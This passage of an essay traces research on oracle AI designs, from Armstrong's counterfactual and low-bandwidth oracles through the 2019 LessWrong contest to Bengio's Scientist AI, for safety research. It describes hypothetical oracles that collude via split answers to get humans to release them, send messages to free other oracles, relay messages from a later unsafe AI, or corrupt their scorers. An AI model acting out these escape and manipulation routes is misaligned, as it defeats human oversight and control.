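One objection applies even if all these conditions are met. An oracle might expect other oracles to reason as it does. If it outputs a message designed to free oracles, it has some evidence that earlier oracles did the same, and that one of them has escaped and will free it before its episode ends. The message doesn't cause any of this, but an agent that treats its own choices as evidence could still prefer to send it. The reader who raised this objection wasn't sure that a superintelligence would think this way. But Armstrong and O'Rorke wanted their design to be safe under pessimistic assumptions, and the reward rule doesn't prevent this reasoning.

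### What a published forecast changes

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, so even a perfect forecast can differ from what happens when people read it.

Take an imaginary company that would make a profit of 6 if nobody saw a forecast. The oracle answers 6. Suppose that investors react to what they read, and that a published forecast of o changes the profit to

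0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o,

so the actual profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The forecast is 1.8 too low, and more training won't improve it, because the oracle's reward never depends on what happens after someone reads the answer.

### Self-confirming predictions

Suppose the builders had instead scored the oracle on what happened after people read its forecast. An answer of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, so the oracle learns to answer 7.8. That leads to 8.88, which leads to about 9.53, and the forecasts keep rising until they reach the value at which

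o = 4.2 + 0.6 × o,

which is 10.5. If the oracle forecasts 10.5, the profit is 10.5. This is a self-confirming prediction, one that comes true, wholly or partly, because people read it. It is perfectly accurate, but without it the profit would have been 6.

There is only one such value in this example, so the oracle has nothing to choose between, but often there are several. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, she loses funding and 10% is correct. An answer of 90% is also correct, because it makes everyone work harder and brings in the money. An oracle scored only on accuracy can pick either answer, and so it decides the company's future for reasons unrelated to the question.

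Armstrong took up the worst case in a 2019 post, *Predicting perverse donors*. The world with a prediction will look much like the world without it, as people tend to assume, only if the prediction hardly changes what they do. A powerful predictor might find a forecast that comes true by leading people into "exotic corners", where they do things they would never otherwise have considered. Whether it would do this depends on how self-confirming such forecasts are compared with ordinary ones, which Armstrong thought very hard to tell, and on how well the AI can explore them. A program trained only on records from before anyone read its forecasts would have no examples of this to learn from, but one that kept learning once people began reading them could pick it up gradually.

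### When an answer about an unread world is useful

A counterfactual oracle gains nothing from self-confirming predictions, but all its answers describe a world in which nobody read them. This is what people need from a warning. Suppose that a dam has a 40% chance of failing this winter if nobody acts, and a 1% chance if engineers reinforce it. An oracle scored on the actual result can't answer 40% or 1%, because the engineers would reinforce the dam if they read 40% and do nothing if they read 1%, making either forecast wrong. It would have to find a number in between that leads to just enough repair work to make the forecast accurate. A counterfactual oracle answers 40%, and the engineers reinforce the dam. Koen Holtman made the general point in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prevent themselves from coming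 true.

The answer is misleading when the reader's response makes up much of the outcome. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the unread-answer question in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), but Heitzig objects that it "describes the wrong world" for someone like the founder, who knew when she asked that she would read the answer. He would have the oracle report a range of values, selected by a fixed rule that leaves it no choice. In simple cases, and under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from the value with no forecast to the self-confirming value that repeated forecasting would reach. For the company above, that would be 6 to 10.5. The range shows the uncertainty, but it is much less convenient for someone who wanted a single number.

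The problem also gets worse as people come to trust the oracle. A commenter on *An Oracle standard trick* imagined traders and generals who rely on an oracle's forecasts every day. If asked about next month's share prices, the oracle would then predict what the market would do if a forecast everybody uses suddenly disappeared.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle avoids this problem because its reward depends on what happens after people read its answer. Its predictions are therefore self-confirming, as Armstrong acknowledged in *Contest*, his 2019 announcement of a prize for good questions to ask an oracle. Its safety comes from the list of possible answers, whose writers leave out any that could do serious harm. The oracle can only choose an answer from the list and can't add an argument or a design of its own.

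This oracle is easiest to use when the best answer is still the best after people hear it. Suppose three projects would score 5, 7 and 6 if the oracle gave no answer, and being named adds 2 to a project's score. The second project is the best answer before the announcement and leads by more afterwards. But if the oracle predicts which road will be quickest tonight and every driver hears the answer, that road fills up and another becomes quicker.

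Armstrong's main example is a funder who can't tell which of a million AI safety projects would do best. The oracle names one team, A, and the funder then picks another, B, at random. The oracle gets its reward if the funder judges after a year that A has done better than B. Because the oracle has no say in choosing B, it can't arrange a weak opponent, and it does best by naming the team most likely to beat a random rival. However, the reward depends on the funder's judgement, so a team that is unusually good at impressing funders would also be a good choice for the oracle. A list of a million teams is also too long for anyone to examine every entry.

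A counterfactual oracle can give similar advice. The funder promises that, if the answer is erased, they will support two randomly chosen teams and compare them after a year. The oracle must name the team it expects to beat others most consistently. If it can earn a reward only when its choice is one of the two, and the probability of erasure (ε) is 1/100, it has a chance of reward about once in 50 million episodes. An ideal oracle would still give its best answer, but one that had to learn from experience would learn very little.

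Combining short answers from several oracles provides more information, but limiting the length of each answer doesn't make the combined message safe. Suppose that a full answer takes 10 bits, and that Alice asks one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle chooses from 32 options, so Alice has 64 options to check, but together the oracles can send any of 1,024 messages. If one of these messages would lead her to release the oracles, each can supply its half, and both gain far more than they would from an honest answer.

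Armstrong and O'Rorke's remedy is to check the first half before asking for the second. Alice runs one oracle, verifies its answer, rewards it and shuts it down, and only then starts the next. This works if Alice can check each half separately, so they thought these oracles were best suited to questions that people can break into small parts and verify one at a time.

### Diagrams and planning models

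*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, soon gave the counterfactual oracle a more formal treatment. It represented question-answering systems as diagrams in which arrows show what influences what. Roughly, a system has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the system's reward. In an ordinary question-answering system, the answer affects the world, and the state of the world determines whether the answer was right. The system therefore has a reason to influence the world and a way to do it. For example, if a respected system predicted that a company would go bankrupt within a week, the prediction could frighten off investors and cause the bankruptcy.

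Everitt and colleagues described erasure as the toss of a biased coin. On heads, people read the answer, but the reward is 0 whatever happens. This cuts the arrows leading to the reward, so the system can influence the world but has no reason to. On tails, a machine later gives a reward of 1 or −1, which gives the system a reason to influence the world, but nobody reads the answer. This cuts the arrow from the answer to the world, so the system has no means of influencing it. A few months later, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) put both cases into a single diagram, with the real world next to an imaginary copy where nobody reads the answer. The answer affects the real world, but the reward depends only on the copy.

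Causal influence diagrams show which influences an oracle's builders have to block, but they can't show whether the builders have thought of every influence. If an answer can corrupt the machine that scores it, the diagram needs an arrow for that influence, and the builders may have left it out. Everitt and colleagues mention that someone made a Super Mario game run arbitrary code just by choosing the right sequence of moves. A designer drawing a diagram of the game would probably have left out the arrow from the player's moves to the game's code.

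Holtman removed the real erasures. His oracle has a learned model of the real world and a copy, used only for planning, in which people always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that would best predict events in the planning world, then displays it in the real one. Alice can therefore read every answer and never has to wait for an erased question to resolve.

The disadvantage is that the oracle must predict how people react to a blank screen without ever having seen them get one. Real erasures provide those observations, which is a good reason to accept them. Holtman suggests that the oracle could learn instead from occasions when people received an answer to a different question, since that answer told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. This should work for people who just happen not to have a forecast, but it's less likely to work for people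 who were counting on one and got a blank screen.

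## The 2019 contest and why the work faded

Both of Armstrong's designs are safer because they restrict what people can ask. To find out how useful the oracles could still be, he offered $1,000 on LessWrong in 2019 for good questions. In *Contest*, he set aside $350 for the best question to a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer, and $350 for the best question to a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a short list. The other $300 was for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. The contest closed on 31 August.

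Armstrong tightened the rules after seeing some of the entries. Entrants had to say how long each episode would last and how the system would calculate the reward by the end of it. This ruled out asking why astronomers have found no sign of alien life, because nothing within the episode would show which answer was right. A week before the deadline, Armstrong complained in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* (2019) that some entrants clearly didn't understand how the oracles worked.

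He announced the winners on 17 June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, and apologised for the delay. Most winners used forum names.

| Prize | Winner | For |
|---|---|---|
| $350 | Wei Dai | Questions to a counterfactual oracle |
| $350, shared | Wei Dai and William_S | Finding crimes; criticising plans |
| $150 | cousin_it | A flaw in oracles whose predictions overlap in time |
| $50 | evhub (Evan Hubinger) | An oracle that imitates a person who can consult it |
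| $50 | Paul Christiano | A critique of Hubinger's idea |
| $25 | Gurkenglas | Measuring how predictable history was |
| $25 | romeostevensit | A list of issues around oracles |

Two thirds of the $300 went to people who had found faults. Dai had suggested during the contest that organisers should reserve some prize money for criticism.

### Predicting work that people would have done

Armstrong thought it was best to ask a counterfactual oracle what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Dai, a computer engineer, proposed asking for the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, during some future period. If an erasure hid the answer, researchers would write their posts as usual and readers would vote on them. A program would reward the oracle for how closely its predictions matched the most popular posts. Without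 an erasure, the researchers could read the oracle's predictions of their future work straight away.

Dai expected this to be safe because the posts would resemble what people would have written anyway. He acknowledged that the oracle might produce text that attacked the program measuring the resemblance, which might require a simpler measure. Another participant asked what would happen if another AI would have written a few of the posts to manipulate readers. The suggested remedy was to have the oracle predict posts on a research team's private forum instead.

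In another of Dai's entries, the oracle predicts what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and a machine immediately carries out the recommendation. Repeating this turns the oracle into an agent. The "master" program that Tallinn had described to Karnofsky in 2011 worked in much the same way, though Dai's version relies on a committee's judgement.

For the low-bandwidth oracle, William_S proposed starting with a plan for building a safe AI and a list of possible lines of criticism. The oracle picks one line, and people pick another at random. They spend a fixed time thinking about both and reward the oracle if its choice is more useful. A bad answer mostly wastes time, but the oracle can't point out a flaw that isn't on the list. The people comparing the two lines might also favour the oracle's choice if they know which it is. Another entrant, who wanted an oracle to rank a million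 experiments, avoided this problem by having people run and judge three random ones before seeing any of the ranking.

Dai's joint-winning entry would have the oracle name a place where police could find evidence of a serious crime. Each answer combines map coordinates with a type of location, such as a basement or a browser history. This stretches the meaning of "low-bandwidth", because a list with one entry for each square metre of land would have about 150 trillion entries, too many to check for safety in advance. Dai described the result as "a minimally intrusive police state".

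### An oracle that imitates a person consulting it

Hubinger wanted to use a counterfactual oracle for iterated amplification, a scheme of Christiano's in which a person and an AI together produce better answers than either could alone, and the AI then learns to imitate the pair. If an erasure hides the oracle's answer to a question Q, a person answers Q with the oracle's help on subquestions. The oracle's loss, a penalty that it tries to keep low, is

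L = d(H(Q | M), M(Q)),

where M(Q) is the oracle's answer, H(Q | M) is the answer of the person who can consult it, and d measures how much the two differ. Suppose that the person asks ten subquestions. The oracle should answer each of them as a person with ten subquestions would, and so on. Ideally, its answer to Q would match the work of an enormous team that never had to exist.

Dai asked whether the oracle might shape its answers to subquestions to make the main answer easier to predict. Hubinger suggested rewarding it only when erasures hid the answers to all the subquestions too. Dai replied that people would then have to work through the whole tree of questions by hand. With ten subquestions per question and six levels below the first, the tree would contain 1,111,111 questions, which would take about 127 years of non-stop work at an hour each. Hubinger agreed that this was a good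 point. Another participant noticed that the oracle could answer every question with a persuasive argument for repeating that same argument. If people were persuaded, they would repeat it and the oracle's predictions would be perfect.

### Messages from a later AI

The criticism that received the most of Armstrong's prize money began as a contest entry. The entry proposed that if the oracle's answer is erased, its users wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle has to predict that message, which might contain a scientific paper or the location of a disaster.

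But users could also chain the oracle's predictions together. In the world where an erasure hides the first answer, they ask again a week later and receive a prediction of what they would write the week after that. They can copy it into their message, so information from ten weeks ahead can reach the first week in ten steps. If an unsafe AI takes over in the tenth week, it can write the message that is copied back to the first. Armstrong's reward rule doesn't protect against this, because it can happen even if every oracle in the chain is honest and has no incentive to influence anyone.

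The later AI would have to care about what happens in a world where the erasure never occurred, and one participant pointed out that it might not. Another entrant estimated that, if it did, reading one message drawn at random from those that people or AIs might send would carry the same chance of disaster as living through the period the message covers. If that chance were 1% a year, a ten-year relay would expose its users to a risk of almost 10% at once.

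The proposed repair was to stop using oracles for N days whenever an erasure hides an answer that looks N days ahead. During the pause, nobody can add another step to the relay. The pauses take up little time if erasures are rare. With weekly questions and one answer in a hundred erased, the oracle is idle about one week in a hundred, and its owner could insure against the loss.

An unsafe AI that appears within the N days can still send a message back one step. The pause also has to cover everyone's oracles, since people could pass on what they learned from a competitor's. Low-bandwidth oracles have a milder version of the problem. If one of the listed actions would stop an unsafe AI from taking over and giving the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle has a reason to recommend a different action.

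### The overlap with supervised learning

During the contest, Dai began to wonder whether entrants were rebuilding supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. He developed the idea in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019), posted on 10 September. He explained that an erasure means the system has selected the current question as a training example. The system hides the program's answer while people or events supply the correct one, then compares the two and adjusts the program.

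Unlike a program trained once on old data, this one never stops learning, and the system chooses its training examples at random after it has answered. If the program can't predict which answers the system will select for training, the training questions can't differ systematically from the ones whose answers people read. Christiano had already described this procedure in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*.

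This guarantee applies only on average. Suppose the system selects 1% of 10,000 questions for training, and one question in a thousand is of an unusual and dangerous kind. There is only about a 10% chance that the 100 training examples include even one such question, so the program may give people several dangerous answers before it learns anything from that kind of question.

Dai thought Armstrong and O'Rorke were wrong, or at least misleading, to call both of their designs safe. An oracle might predict that a hostile government or AI would gain control of its training signal, and give answers that suited that government or AI. An imperfect imitation of a person might turn out to have inhuman values. And training might not produce a program that optimizes only for the current question.

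### What training actually produces

Christiano pressed this last point in the contest thread. The argument for a counterfactual oracle is that manipulation earns no reward, so an oracle that seeks reward won't manipulate. He objected that training might not produce a system that seeks reward. He wanted an argument that training would find a system that doesn't manipulate people.

As in 2012, the difficulty is that more than one goal can fit the same rewards. A program that optimizes its accuracy on all future questions may score the same in training as one that optimizes only for the current question, but behave very differently once people start reading its answers.

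In the discussion of Dai's post, a participant called Ofer gave the example of a training method that leaves a program unchanged if it succeeds in an episode and scrambles it completely if it fails. Each update depends on only one episode, but after a very long run the surviving program is likely to be one that succeeds in every later episode, perhaps by making those episodes easier. Dai pointed out that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, works differently because it adjusts the program away from anything that raises the current loss. Christiano said that most algorithms in use were known to optimise roughly for the current episode. Hubinger still thought that training might produce a program with longer-term aims if such programs were simpler or easier to find.

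Christiano's objection removes the assurance that the reward rule had seemed to offer, but it doesn't show that a trained oracle would be dangerous. He doubted that erasures were necessary, and he was not troubled by a predictor that settled on self-confirming forecasts as long as nothing in it was working against people.

### Why the work faded

In June 2019, Everitt and colleagues expected the counterfactual approach to help with incentive problems in many other areas. Research on oracles continued for a while. In 2020, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy, Olle Häggström and Armstrong proposed using chess to test how well people can use advice they can't check. A player would receive advice from a much stronger program without knowing whether the advice was meant to make them win or lose. Holtman published his version of the counterfactual oracle in 2021. After that, there was little direct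 work on Armstrong's two designs.

None of the main participants seems to have published an explanation of why the work faded, but they documented several of the difficulties at the time. Armstrong wrote in *Contest* that making an oracle safe meant giving up the freedom to ask any question or to clarify terms in a long discussion, and that a counterfactual oracle's answer might not mean anything in the real world. Dai showed that much of the design was already familiar from machine learning. Any claim about how far these difficulties caused the decline is an inference.

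The best explanation is probably that safety researchers had begun asking different questions. In June 2019, Hubinger and four co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which examined how a trained system could end up with a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They called the problem of preventing this "inner alignment". Armstrong's designs specify a reward and assume an oracle that pursues it, so they can't work as intended until someone solves that problem. The problem came up repeatedly in the contest thread, and Hubinger said that his own entry failed without a solution.

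Eric Drexler, a colleague of Armstrong's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each performing a limited task, with no single agent in charge. He also argued that people could readily prevent superintelligent oracles from colluding, for instance by making them different and having them look for each other's mistakes. People who accepted this, and it is hard to tell how many did, had less reason to design a single oracle on the assumption that it wanted to escape.

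Large language models probably mattered more. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and by July someone had asked, in a forum post that linked to the contest, about the dangers of having a future GPT write an Alignment Forum post. That idea is close to Dai's winning entry. A language model learns from text that people have already written, so its first stage of training needs no erasures. Language models also gave researchers real predictors to study.

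Commercial demand for agents explains why companies didn't build oracles better than it explains why a few researchers stopped designing them around 2020. The timing also suggests that Armstrong's change of job wasn't the original cause. The work had already slowed when he announced a new company, Aligned AI, in February 2022, and the Future of Humanity Institute didn't close until April 2024. His departure did mean that the work lost its most persistent author.

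### Forecasts that change the outcome

Machine-learning researchers separately took up a related problem. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied programs whose forecasts alter the data they later learn from. They showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable forecast if the forecasts affect the data weakly enough and the loss function has a suitable shape. The forecasts for the imaginary company settled at 10.5 in this way.

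An oracle that plans ahead may not choose the self-confirming forecast. Under Armstrong's rule, S = 2oF − o², that forecast of 10.5 scores about 110, while a forecast of 20 leads to a profit of 16.2 and scores 248. The less accurate forecast scores more because the rule gives higher scores when the profit is high. This is harmless only if the oracle can't affect the profit. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues studied this kind of problem and found that scoring rules could bring forecasts as close as desired to self-consistent ones when there are two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, but that this was impossible with more than two outcomes.

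Hubinger returned to the subject with four other colleagues in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which treats language models as predictors of text and discusses self-fulfilling prophecies as a risk. One of its main concerns resembles the relay objection. If someone asks a model for a brilliant research paper from the future, the model may predict that an AI wrote the paper and imitate that AI.

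### Scientist AI

The most ambitious revival is Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit in Montreal, LawZero, to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropists according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The central part of Scientist AI is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

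Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, say that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They want to train a predictor that is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write without imitating them. Training rewards the predictor only for how well it accounts for a fixed set of data, so the consequences of its answers don't affect the reward. An erasure has the same effect, but it requires someone to hide answers.

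Bengio and colleagues also try to say what training will produce, which is what Christiano had asked for. They prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group randomly initialised predictors by the size of their errors and take the highest proportion of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that proportion. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is also a trillion, the upper limit is 1, so the formula doesn't constrain the probability.

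The proof is easy once one assumes that C exists, so the case depends on R and C both being small. R may be small because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which are unlikely to arise by chance, and C may be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a capable system. R is especially hard to estimate because it includes random networks that happen to predict very well, and these are far too rare to sample.

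The 2026 paper drops the earlier approach of having the predictor answer as if nobody will read its forecast. Before releasing a forecast q, separate software checks what the probability would be if people received q, and looks for a value of q that matches that probability. For Heitzig's startup founder, both 10% and 90% qualify. The software must then choose between them using a rule that people have written down and inspected, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. The predictor no longer makes this choice, but the forecast still influences the company's future.

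Sometimes no forecast matches the outcome that follows its release. With the dam from earlier, this would happen if the engineers reinforced it whenever the forecast risk was at least 20%. The paper suggests releasing a forecast with roughly the smallest mismatch, which in this case is a forecast of 20%. The engineers would do the repairs, but a counterfactual oracle's answer of 40% would be more informative.

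The same software acts as a guardrail. It uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would increase the chance of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the software withholds the prediction.

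LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its proof does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. The main criticism concerns the last of these. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum essay on Bengio's related work, argues that no theorem about training can stop somebody from adding the software that turns a predictor into an agent.

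Bengio intends to add such software himself. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in April 2026, he said he had presented his predictors as "safe oracles", but that people were demanding agents. LawZero would first use the predictor to block dangerous actions by other companies' agents. It would then build its own agent by asking the predictor which actions were likely to achieve a user's goal safely. Bengio believes that similar mathematics can support a guarantee for this agent too. Critics doubt that the approach will be as sound in practice as in theory, or ready in time to matter. By the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model on the scale of the leading companies' would cost billions.
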